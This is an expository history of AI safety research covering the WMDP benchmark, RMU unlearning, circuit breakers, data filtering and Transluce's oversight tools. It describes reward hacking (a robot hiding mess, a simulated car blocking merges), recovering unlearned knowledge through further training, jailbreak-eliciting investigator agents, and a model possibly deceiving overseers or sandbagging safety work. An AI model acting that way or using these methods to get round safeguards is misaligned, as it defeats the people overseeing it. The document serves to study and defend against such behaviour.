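A better answer is that safety depends on somebody measuring general ability. Ren and colleagues could not have calculated a capabilities correlation without MMLU and the 11 other tests. Hendrycks argued on The Cognitive Revolution that academics had been so afraid of exaggerating what models could do that ChatGPT took the world by surprise. He also said that governments could not limit the pace of AI development without some way to measure it, including questions too hard for people. He did distinguish between tests, and he wanted scores to stay low on the test of practical virology skills that he was preparing.

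How much harm the benchmarks did depends on what developers would have done without them. Without the Remote Labor Index, they would probably have done much the same, because companies already had commercial reasons to build agents that can do paid work. MMLU's effect is harder to judge. In 2020 many language researchers were still testing grammar and common sense, and Hendrycks says he wanted to turn their attention to knowledge. If he succeeded, he probably also helped developers find out sooner which models and training data gave them more of it. Hendrycks believes computing power and data drove most of the progress. If so, MMLU's effect was small, but nobody has measured it.

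## The Center for AI Safety's work on hazardous knowledge

Dan Hendrycks and Steven Basart were testing in 2020 whether image classifiers could recognise a lighthouse in a cartoon, and by 2024 they were testing language models for knowledge about weapons. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions measure hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge in a model that could help someone cause mass harm. The paper also presented a method of unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest.

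Hendrycks's 2021 agenda and its 2022 revision had already called for work on both. Li and colleagues cite the agenda for one of their main arguments, that a user who gets past a model's refusals gains little if the model lacks the relevant knowledge. In their appendix, they also answer a questionnaire from Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 paper on how a project affects existential risk and general ability. They write that unlearning removes abilities and adds none, so it easily satisfies the rule against capabilities externalities. They also concede that a list of questions about weapons could guide an attacker.

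Researchers can fill in such a form after choosing a project, so the form is weak evidence that the rule led Hendrycks to WMDP, though the topic fits the rule well. Basart's contribution is harder to identify because he is one of more than 50 authors, many of them from the centre.

The paper gives more topical reasons. In October 2023 a White House executive order called for research into whether AI could help people develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons. Governments and AI companies were already building tests for this, but they kept the tests private, ran them by hand and covered only a few specific routes to an attack. Li and colleagues objected that a model could do badly on these tests and still help someone carry out an attack by another route, and that outside researchers could not work on reducing a danger they could not measure. These circumstances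 explain the timing of WMDP better than the idea behind it, which Hendrycks had already published.

MMLU drew on existing exams, but there are no public exams in hazardous knowledge, so academics and technical consultants wrote the questions for WMDP. The dataset cost more than $200,000. Many of its authors came from two partner organisations, Scale AI and the pandemic-prevention non-profit SecureBio. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, shares the senior position at the end of the author list with Hendrycks, and SecureBio's Anjali Gopal is one of the leading authors. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also took part.

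### Questions that stand in for dangerous ones

A public test of dangerous knowledge could itself teach people something dangerous. Li and colleagues dealt with this by sorting knowledge into three levels and drawing the questions from the middle one. The lowest level is general science, which a model should keep. The highest is information that would directly help an attacker, which nobody should publish.

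Each question is meant to cover a precursor, a neighbour or a component of something in the top level. A precursor is knowledge a person would need first, so a model without it is unlikely to have what follows. Neighbours are the safer facts in topics that also contain harmful ones. Components are single parts of something that is dangerous only as a whole, and this approach suited cyberattacks. When a part was useful for both attack and defence, the writers preferred knowledge that mainly helps attackers, because a model that forgot biosafety procedures would be worse for everyone.

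The researchers began with threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would go through and where a language model might help. They used these to choose topics, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The finished set has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

Next, the team dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts reviewed each question in those subjects. Lawyers then helped the team check the question set against US export-control rules.

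The screening removed 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept as a private test set. If WMDP is a good stand-in, a model's score on the public questions should be close to its score on the private ones. They tested Zephyr-7B, a small open model, before and after unlearning, and the two scores were similar both times. This is encouraging, but they tested only one model. The private questions also came from the same writers and had the same format, so the check provides little evidence about whether either set predicts what a person could do with the model's help.

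Li and colleagues argued that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a high score is weaker evidence of danger because the model may still be unable to combine facts into a working plan. They suggested that a score above some threshold should prompt closer testing by human experts. They noted that many biology questions came from open-access papers that models had probably trained on, so a model might recognise an answer without understanding it.

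### How RMU works

Their unlearning method, RMU, stands for "representation misdirection for unlearning". A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU corrupts the activations for hazardous text and leaves those for other text alone.

The first of its two loss terms, the forget loss, is

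$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $t$ runs over the $L_f$ tokens of a hazardous text, and $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ stands for the activations at one chosen layer of the model being changed. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ has length 1 and a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, and $c$ sets how far to stretch it. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over texts. The second term, the retain loss, is

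$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t)-M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $t$ runs over the $L_r$ tokens of a harmless text and $M_{\text{frozen}}$ is the original model. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, with $\alpha$ setting how much the harmless text counts.

Suppose each token's activations were only two numbers, with $\mathbf{u}=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $c=100$. The target for hazardous text would be $(60,\,80)$. A hazardous token with activations $(1,\,2)$ would have a forget loss of $59^2+78^2=9{,}565$, which falls to zero only when its activations reach the target. The later layers have never processed activations that large, so they can no longer process the text correctly. A harmless token with the same activations would have no loss as long as they stayed at $(1,\,2)$.

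Li and colleagues did not use the WMDP questions in the method. For biology, the hazardous texts were research papers, and for cybersecurity they were passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The harmless texts came from Wikipedia. The method adjusts only three layers, which reduces the computation it needs. The researchers did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of ordinary chemical knowledge.

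The table gives accuracy before and after RMU. Guessing scores 25%, and the last two columns are subjects within MMLU.

| Model | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | All of MMLU (%) | MMLU virology (%) | MMLU computer security (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 52.4 | 65.0 |
| with RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 25.9 | 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 | 57.2 | 84.0 |
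| with RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 | 22.3 | 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 | 50.0 | 80.0 |
| with RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 | 34.3 | 58.0 |

RMU brought both WMDP scores close to chance and lowered overall MMLU accuracy by only one or two points. None of the three earlier unlearning methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B did nearly as well. The one that lowered the biology score most left it at 43.8% and reduced MMLU accuracy by seven points.

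Most of the damage doesn't show in the overall MMLU figure, because only a few of the exam's subjects are related to weapons. College biology fell only from 68.1% to 63.2% in Zephyr-7B, but introductory virology fell to about the level of guessing in two of the three models, a loss a medical student would notice. Li and colleagues suggested that companies could give vetted virologists and security professionals the original model and everyone else the unlearned one.

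A later finding about WMDP makes the biology results harder to interpret. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. A model that had lost only the hazardous facts could still use that strategy, yet the RMU models scored between 31% and 34%. The most likely explanation is that RMU disrupts how a model handles any text on the subject, which would also account for the virology scores.

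RMU may not fully remove the knowledge. Li and colleagues could not read the answers from the unlearned models' internal activations with simple classifiers, but further training restored the cybersecurity knowledge. They had designed RMU for companies that keep their weights private and said it would not protect a model anyone can download. In later tests, other researchers often recovered knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed.

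### From representation engineering to circuit breakers

RMU grew out of representation engineering, which Andy Zou, Long Phan, Hendrycks and others introduced in 2023. Researchers using this approach look for patterns across a whole layer's activations that correspond to something meaningful, such as a body of knowledge, and then change those patterns to change the model's behaviour. The approach works at a level between that of most training methods, which adjust a model according to its output, and that of some interpretability researchers, who try to trace its behaviour to individual neurons.

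The first version of the unlearning method, CUT, followed this idea closely. It pushed the activations on hazardous text in a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding of the subject. Li and colleagues then tested which parts of CUT mattered and found that the direction didn't, because making the activations larger was enough. They replaced the direction with a random one and renamed the method RMU. RMU's choice of where to intervene therefore came from representation engineering, but its success is not evidence that anyone had found where a model represents expertise.

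Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, extended RMU from removing knowledge to stopping harmful answers in general. Hendrycks was again the last author. His affiliations on the paper are the centre and Gray Swan AI, a security company where several of the others also worked. They trained models on two sets of text, one that makes a model produce harmful material and one of ordinary conversation. Write $r$ for a model's activations on the first set and $s$ for its activations on the second. The loss is

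$$c_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(r_{\text{orig}},\,r_{\text{new}})\big)+c_r\,\lVert s_{\text{orig}}-s_{\text{new}}\rVert_2$$

where "orig" marks the original model and "new" the one in training. The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so training stops pushing once they reach a right angle. The second term is RMU's retain loss in slightly different form. Training begins with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weights on both.

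RMU needed careful tuning of $c$, but this version has no such setting because its target is only to differ from what the model did before. The trained model begins a harmful answer and then breaks down into nonsense or a refusal. The approach does not depend on recognising the attack, since any successful attack has to lead the model to the same kind of output.

Zou and colleagues measured how often a model complied with harmful requests, averaged over nine kinds of attack and one condition with no attack:

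| Model | Compliance with harmful requests (%) | Conversation quality (MT-Bench score) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, trained to refuse | 76.7 | 7.60 |
| Mistral-7B, adversarially trained | 31.7 | 6.00 |
| Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | 9.8 | 7.53 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained to refuse | 38.1 | 8.05 |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 3.8 | 8.00 |

The second row connects this work to image robustness. Adversarial training made language models worse at ordinary tasks, and it had similarly made image classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. Circuit breakers avoided most of that loss. Zou and colleagues also applied them to a model that accepts images and found that it resisted images altered to make it produce harmful text.

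### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

If hazardous knowledge can be restored after it is removed from a model, it might be better to keep it out of the training data in the first place. Li and colleagues had considered this and were sceptical, because most people who use a model have no say in its training data, and an attacker could put the missing information back by training the model further. O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, set out to measure how hard that would be.

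Their filter has two stages. In the first, a program passes any document with fewer than two terms from a blocklist. In the second, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 examples reads the rest and decides which are really about the hazardous topics. The first stage passes more than 91% of documents, so few reach the classifier, and running it took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

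O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of general web text followed by 50 billion tokens with more science and instructions. The strongest filter removed every document that the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the first phase and 9.4% in the second. A weaker filter used the classifier in the second phase and removed 5.0% of the documents there.

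The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on WMDP biology. When they had to judge each WMDP biology answer without seeing the alternatives, they scored no better than guessing. More importantly, they resisted tampering through 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

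Unlike a model treated with RMU, a filtered model can still understand dangerous information when someone supplies it, for example through a search tool. Circuit breakers helped with this, and combining them with filtering worked better than either defence alone, though none of the defences held against every attack. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to go further by training models on deliberately false biology, but this failed and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspected that the models had learned from the biology-like text to guess better on multiple-choice questions.

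These experiments connect the centre's work to dataset curation. The 500 billion tokens came from DCLM, the filtered web collection of Ludwig Schmidt's group. Schmidt's colleagues had looked for pages that make a model more capable, while O'Brien and colleagues looked for pages that make it more dangerous. Both groups used automatic filters that needed little compute, and both trained new models. The blocklist came from WMDP, specifically the papers that Li and colleagues had released for unlearning.

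That last choice also weakens the evidence. The question-writers had used those papers as sources, so a blocklist drawn from them is likely to catch the material WMDP tests but might miss other hazardous knowledge. The models were also small by 2025 standards, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the biology questions. A much stronger model might infer some of the missing facts from the science that remained in its training data.

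Companies had also begun to filter, but published little about it. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned removing harmful content from their training data, but none explained precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. The following year, for example, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described removing sexual content and personal data before training, and left filters for particular dangers to future models. Reflection AI is an American company that releases its models' weights, so it is the kind of developer that Deep Ignorance was written for.

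### The Virology Capabilities Test and the use of WMDP in 2026

By 2024, GPT-4 was scoring 82.2% on WMDP biology, which left little room to distinguish stronger models. The centre's next test in this field, the 2025 Virology Capabilities Test, covers practical laboratory work.

SecureBio and the centre led the project. Researchers from MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC also took part, Chow reported for TIME in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. According to *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, virologists with doctorates wrote and checked 322 questions, many with images, about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. The writers avoided anything a person could find with a web search and aimed for tacit knowledge, the kind people normally pick up by working in a laboratory.

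Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on the test, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Because a general test is hard on specialists, the researchers also gave each virologist questions from their own field, and o3 outscored 94% of the virologists. The centre recommended that companies keep these abilities out of public models and give them only to researchers at institutions with proper safety procedures. It also reported that xAI had added safeguards because of the results. Hendrycks advised xAI, so its response is a poor guide to how other companies reacted.

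Scores have continued to rise. Reflection AI tested 13 models with public weights on the 107 text-only questions from the July 2026 version. The best model scored 56.4% and Reflection AI's own model, Beam, scored 52%, while experts scored 21.1%.

In the same report, Reflection AI used WMDP only for chemistry and relied on newer tests for biology. The 13 models scored between 58.6% and 78.2% on the 408 chemistry questions, and Beam scored 62.4%. GPT-4 had scored 64.7% in 2024. Reflection AI rated Beam's chemical-weapons risk as limited, partly because other downloadable models had as much knowledge or more. Because this standard is relative, the amount of knowledge a new model can have without counting as an added danger rises with the knowledge that open models already contain.

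WMDP also remains a standard test for unlearning methods. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it to evaluate a method that revises RMU's second term. RMU allows any change to the model but penalises those that affect harmless text. Wang and colleagues instead identify the activation directions that harmless text hardly uses and allow changes only in those directions. They report more thorough forgetting than earlier methods.

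However, the questions have been public since 2024, which is becoming a problem. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that a model can look more capable than it is when test questions resemble its training data.

### What carried over from image robustness

The benchmark is the most obvious carryover from robustness research. Like ImageNet-C, WMDP measures a proxy for what its makers care about, and researchers are not supposed to train on the test items. Reporting WMDP and MMLU scores together resembles reporting shifted and standard accuracy together. Like relative robustness, it exposes methods that make a model worse at everything.

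Models could still take shortcuts. A language model can pick the longest answer, much as an image classifier can mistake green pasture for a cow. O'Brien and colleagues responded as a robustness researcher might have. They gave three language models the answer options without the questions, discarded every item the models could still get right, and used the remaining 868.

Other parts of the work had no precedent in ImageNet-R. The goal was now to lower a model's score. The researchers had to keep the hardest questions secret, although image benchmarks had been published with their hardest pictures included. Graduate students and crowdworkers had been enough to build those benchmarks, but this work required biologists and export lawyers. The researchers also had to plan for an opponent who could retrain the model, a problem that does not arise with natural shifts such as snow.

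The largest difference is that Taori and colleagues could check synthetic tests against unaltered photographs, whereas nobody can let people build weapons to find out whether WMDP scores predict success.

Reflection AI came somewhat closer with a small trial. It gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to write a plan for recreating a known dangerous virus, with no laboratory and only a language model to help. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Both models score more than twice as high as experts on the text-only virology questions, yet the expert who graded the plans gave 17 of the 20 no points. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, which accounts for most of the difference between the groups. The trial is too small to estimate the risk, and it did not test whether any plan would work. But it suggests that a model can outscore experts on a written test and still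 be of little use to most novices.

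## Jacob Steinhardt: from robustness to tools for overseeing language models

Jacob Steinhardt worked with Dan Hendrycks on ImageNet-R, MMLU and "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", but he had written about AI safety before any of them. In 2016, while at Stanford, he was one of the six authors of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which tried to turn worries about AI into experiments that machine-learning researchers could run. Its subject is accidents, meaning harm that a system's designers did not intend. An imaginary cleaning robot illustrates five problems:

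- side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster
- reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it covers the mess up
- scalable oversight: nobody can check every decision, such as whether an object on the floor is rubbish or a lost phone
- safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket
- distribution shift: the robot learned to clean in a factory, so it uses harsh chemicals in an office, or washes somebody's pet with soap

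Amodei and colleagues wanted a model under distribution shift to usually perform well and to detect when it was performing badly. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R mainly measure how well a model performs. Steinhardt had just worked with Percy Liang on detecting poor performance by estimating a model's error rate on new, unlabelled data. This can work even when the model performs very badly, because the method only needs to estimate a high error rate.

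Steinhardt later moved from distribution shift to scalable oversight, both of which were already on this list. Like Hendrycks, he was concerned with safety before he changed subjects. Amodei, Steinhardt and colleagues wrote that researchers could discuss accidents without extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents, which tended to make the discussion too speculative. By 2022, however, Steinhardt had come to think that most machine-learning researchers underrated this kind of thought experiment.

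### A contest to predict AI progress

In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a forecasting platform. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, and shared $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. Two of the benchmarks were MMLU and MATH, which Steinhardt had helped create. A third tested robustness to adversarial changes in images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes.

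| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 (%) | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-10 with adversarial changes | 70.4 | 66.6 |

Both language results fell outside the range the forecasters had given a 90% probability. Progress was slower than they expected only on the robustness benchmark. Steinhardt found this "somewhat worrying", because it suggested that abilities were improving quickly and safety properties slowly.

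Google released Minerva, which scored 50.3% on MATH, on the day the forecasts closed. The best earlier score was about 7%, so if Minerva had come out a day later, language models would have fallen short of the MATH forecast. The robustness result is weak evidence for a general lag, since it was less than four points below the forecast and within the forecasters' range. It also concerned adversarial changes, and CLIP had already made large gains on natural shifts.

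The next year's results are much stronger evidence of rapid progress in language models. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt reported that the best scores had risen to 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The Hypermind forecasters had again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. Steinhardt had published his own forecasts in 2022, and this time both results were well within his range. He concluded that the gain on MMLU had come mainly from making models bigger, without any training aimed at the exam. He also noted that he had made the mistake of forgetting that developers usually train bigger models on more data.

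### More Is Different for AI

Steinhardt explained his change of outlook in *More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts from early 2022. The contest's forecasts may have helped prompt the posts. In August 2021 the best score on MATH was 6.9%, and Steinhardt called it a "big update" that forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025. The contest's first results cannot have prompted the posts, because they came out about six months later.

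The series takes its name from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that a large enough change in quantity can produce a change in kind. Uranium, for example, starts a nuclear reaction only when enough of it is packed tightly together. Steinhardt argued that machine learning behaves similarly. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically to do this. He concluded that future systems would probably fail in ways that no existing system does, and that these failures might appear too suddenly for researchers to wait for them before responding.

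Steinhardt contrasted two ways of thinking about risk, which he called Engineering and Philosophy. Engineers study problems in existing systems, while philosophers reason about very advanced systems, often with thought experiments. He had started out mostly on the engineering side, but came to think that taking the engineering approach's own evidence seriously meant giving thought experiments considerable weight, because that evidence showed that trends kept breaking. He still argued that well-chosen experiments on current systems reveal a lot about future ones.

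Engineers and philosophers both consider distribution shift important, but they disagree about it in a way that bears directly on Steinhardt's own change of subject. In his description, philosophers might expect more training data to fix most of the robustness problems that engineers study, such as those of self-driving cars. They worry more about whether a system will behave well in situations where people cannot provide the right answer even in principle, a problem that more such data cannot solve. Steinhardt also recalled that in machine translation a general algorithm had replaced years of specialised engineering. He did not apply the example to image robustness, though CLIP had recently done much the same to the purpose-built methods there.

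Critics later disputed whether abilities appear suddenly. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* reports on work led by Rylan Schaeffer, who argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The whole answer is right with probability $p^5$, which is 3% when $p$ is 0.5 and 77% when $p$ is 0.95. If researchers score only whole answers, steady improvement on individual digits then looks like a sudden jump in ability.

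This is a good objection to claims about sharp thresholds. It is weaker against Steinhardt's series, which also counted gradual changes as emergent if they led to something qualitatively new. A model that gets half the digits right is also of little use to someone who needs the correct sum.

### What his group studied from 2021 to 2024

Around the time of these posts, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Steinhardt published an experiment on reward misspecification, the mistake of rewarding a system for something slightly different from what its designers want. In one simulation, a program controls a car about to join a motorway. The designers want short journeys for everybody, but reward the program for the average speed of all the cars. Small neural networks let the car join, but larger ones learned to stop it before it merged, because merging slows down everyone else.

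An invented example shows how stopping can raise the reward. If the car joins ten others and all eleven travel at 20 metres per second, the average speed is 20. If it stays put and the other ten travel at 25, the average is $250/11 \approx 22.7$, so the reward is higher even though one driver never arrives. Tests on small networks would not have revealed the problem, because the two goals seemed to agree until the network was large enough to exploit the difference. This experiment supports Steinhardt's claim about new kinds of failure more directly than MATH scores do, though only in a simulation.

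Other papers studied language models' internal activations. Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Steinhardt (2022) looked for latent knowledge, meaning what a model's activations indicate about whether a statement is true, regardless of what the model writes. Their method pairs each question with the answers "yes" and "no", then looks for a pattern in the activations that gives the two versions opposite truth values, without using labelled answers. Across six models and ten sets of questions, it was 4% more accurate on average than the model's own answers, and it stayed accurate when the prompt pushed the model towards wrong answers.

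In the same year, Kevin Wang, Steinhardt and others worked out which 26 of GPT-2's components enable it to finish a sentence with the right person's name. The explanation was unusually complete, but it took a team of researchers and covered only one simple skill in a small model.

The group also tried to automate forecasting. Its first forecasting benchmark, Autocast, came out in 2022, when language models were much worse than people at predicting events. Two years later, Danny Halawi, Steinhardt and others built a system that searches the news before making a prediction, and reported that it came close to the average forecast of a human crowd. In *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting and disclosed the conflict of interest, named their paper among several that, in its view, had misled the public by not presenting their results carefully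 enough. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares AI systems with the best human forecasters, announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

### Why Steinhardt co-founded Transluce

Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, a researcher at MIT, founded Transluce in 2024 as a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for understanding AI systems. Transluce's founding letter gives two main reasons. The first is scale, since a model has millions of internal signals and an almost unlimited number of possible prompts, while existing methods of studying it required a lot of manual work, as Steinhardt knew from the GPT-2 study. The second is independence, since the founders wrote that companies "cannot be the primary arbiters of their safety" because safety can conflict with their commercial interests.

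They planned to publish the tools, try them first on models with public weights so that outsiders could check the results, and then work with AI companies and governments. One reader replied that people will tune their models to any measure they can access. The reader pointed out that a private testing service would at least have a record of how many times a company had tried to pass.

An early tool shows which groups of neurons are active when a model answers a question. One user reported asking a Llama model how many times the letter r occurs in "berry" and getting the answer zero. The active groups included neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed those neurons, the model correctly answered two. This is one person's anecdote, but it shows how someone can use the tool to test a suspected cause by removing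 it.

### Training one model to search another

A failure can be too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests, a test of 1,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of catching it, yet a service that handles a billion requests will produce about 1,000 such answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce the behaviour, then uses the highest of these probabilities to predict the risk of that behaviour over far more requests.

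Transluce's investigator agents instead go looking for prompts that cause the failure. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained a language model to write prompts that make another model, the target, produce a chosen response. Steinhardt, Schwettmann and Percy Liang were among the authors. Training has three stages:

1. The researchers run ordinary prompts through the target and save its responses. They then train the investigator in reverse, to guess the prompt from the response. Producing a response is easy and finding a prompt for it is hard, so this gives them plenty of examples cheaply.
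2. The investigator writes several prompts for each desired response. The researchers measure how likely each prompt makes that response, and train the investigator to prefer the better ones.
3. They repeat the second stage several times, each time penalising prompts like those that earlier rounds found.

The last stage prevents the investigator from using the same trick every time. To get "over the lazy dog" out of a model, for instance, one can ask it to repeat the phrase, which reveals little about the model. One can also write "The quick brown fox jumps" and let the model continue. In round $i$, a prompt $x$ for a response $y$ earns the reward

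$$\log p_m(y\mid x)-\lambda\,\log p^{(i-1)}(x\mid y)$$

where $p_m(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the target gives the response, $p^{(i-1)}(x\mid y)$ is the probability that the earlier investigators would have written that prompt, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the two logarithms are −1 and −2 for the request to repeat, and −3 and −10 for the unfinished sentence. Without a penalty the request to repeat wins, by −1 to −3. With $\lambda=0.5$ it earns $-1+1=0$ and the unfinished sentence earns $-3+5=2$, so the investigator learns the new strategy. A separate part of the training objective keeps the prompts close to natural language, because gibberish can also manipulate a model but is easy to detect.

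The investigator can also work from a description. The researchers might give it the question "Why do veins appear blue?" and the false answer "due to deoxygenated blood", and another language model then judges whether the target has made that claim. Li and colleagues obtained the false statements they were looking for 85% of the time, and strange behaviours they adapted from a psychiatric manual more than 80% of the time. These figures measure how well the search works, not how often Llama-3.1 8B, the main target, gives false answers to ordinary questions. Each investigator wrote only a single prompt, so the method could not find failures that develop over a long conversation.

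In a later Transluce project, Chowdhury and colleagues looked for harmful behaviour that realistic prompts could trigger. Training the investigator is difficult because if none of its prompts produces the behaviour, they all get the same score and it learns nothing. The researchers therefore developed the propensity bound (PRBO), a lower limit on how often and how strongly a model's responses fit a written description, and used it to guide the search. On 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, *3b1b Talent*, Transluce reports that the investigators found models encouraging self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts. The models tested included versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. Because the PRBO is a lower limit, a high value is evidence of a problem, but a low value may only mean that the search failed.

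### Docent and the reading of transcripts

An agent's transcript records its commands, their results and often its reasoning. One collection of transcripts can contain 400 million tokens, far more than anyone can read. Docent, another Transluce tool, uses a language model to read them. The user might start with a vague worry, such as whether an agent is cheating on its tasks. Docent prompts the user with examples and questions until they have an exact definition, then finds the cases that fit it.

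Transluce used Docent to investigate why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench than its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex. The newer model ran out of time on 49% of its attempts, compared with 29% for the older one. The benchmark's instructions did not mention a time limit. Transluce's summary attributes the drop to these time-outs rather than to weaker ability. That is plausible, but the score fell much less than time-outs rose, so many of the extra time-outs were probably on tasks that the older model also failed. Running both models without a time limit would be a better test. Docent still helped by revealing the time-outs, which the score alone did not show and which a developer would address differently from a lack of ability.

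Transluce has also returned to the problem of latent knowledge. Its Predictive Concept Decoders turn a model's activations into a short list of concepts described in words, then use the list to answer questions about the model's behaviour. According to Transluce, the decoders became more accurate and easier to interpret with more training, and could reveal a secret hint that the model had used without disclosing it.

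### The case for specialised overseers

In a 2026 essay, Steinhardt gave the general argument for these tools. As AI systems improve, their mistakes become harder for people to notice, so people need assistants that are better than any human at oversight. General-purpose models would become that good too late, because the systems that needed overseeing would by then be equally capable. Steinhardt therefore wants to train smaller models for oversight alone.

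This could work because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, it is hard to find a prompt that makes a coding assistant insert malicious code, but easy to confirm that a given prompt does so by looking at the resulting code. An automatic check can then serve as the reward in training, and developers can use as much computing power as they can afford. Mathematics and programming, where computers can also check answers, are among the areas where AI has improved fastest.

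Steinhardt's best evidence comes from a 2024 Transluce project. A model that Transluce trained from Llama 8B scored higher than GPT-4 at describing what activates a neuron, although GPT-4 was probably about ten times larger. The score measured how well another language model could predict the neuron's real activity from the description. Steinhardt conceded that Transluce's model had probably learned to write in a way that suits that other model, but when he checked some descriptions by hand, the higher-scoring ones seemed better.

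If a small model can be an expert overseer, safety researchers can study the most capable systems without having to build them. This would serve much the same purpose as Hendrycks's rule against capabilities externalities. Steinhardt also hoped it would let people without a commercial interest in the systems do this work.

The plan depends on how many oversight problems are easy to check. A reader of the essay asked about cheating that fools expert programmers and about a model that deliberately does poor work on safety research. Steinhardt replied that such questions should break down into simpler ones that an overseer can check. Nobody has yet shown this for deliberate deception. The reader also worried that a capable model would learn to deceive any overseer used in its training. Steinhardt hoped that a sufficiently powerful overseer would catch the deception. Using overseers only for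 audits would give models less chance to learn how to fool them, but would also make the overseers less useful.

### How far the search resembles a robustness test

The 2025 survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* pairs causes of distribution shift with problems in AI safety and argues that researchers can adapt some methods from one field to the other. ImageNet-A, the set of photographs that fooled a ResNet-50, is a clear forerunner of investigator agents. In both cases, researchers look for inputs that make a model fail even though it does well on standard tests. But an investigator agent writes its own inputs and improves at this with training.

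A model's robustness is harder to measure with investigators than with ImageNet-R. ImageNet-R is a fixed set of labelled pictures, so two classifiers' error rates on it are directly comparable. An investigator's success rate depends on the target's weaknesses, the investigator's own skill, and another model's judgement of what counts as a failure. Effective robustness has no obvious equivalent here, because there is no baseline for how many failures a search should find in a model of a given ability.

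Rare failures can also occur without a distribution shift. The ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm could have come from the same population of requests as the developer's tests, and with enough users, somebody will eventually send one. More testing of the same kind would in principle find such a failure, whereas testing a classifier on more ordinary photographs would not show how it handles embroidery.

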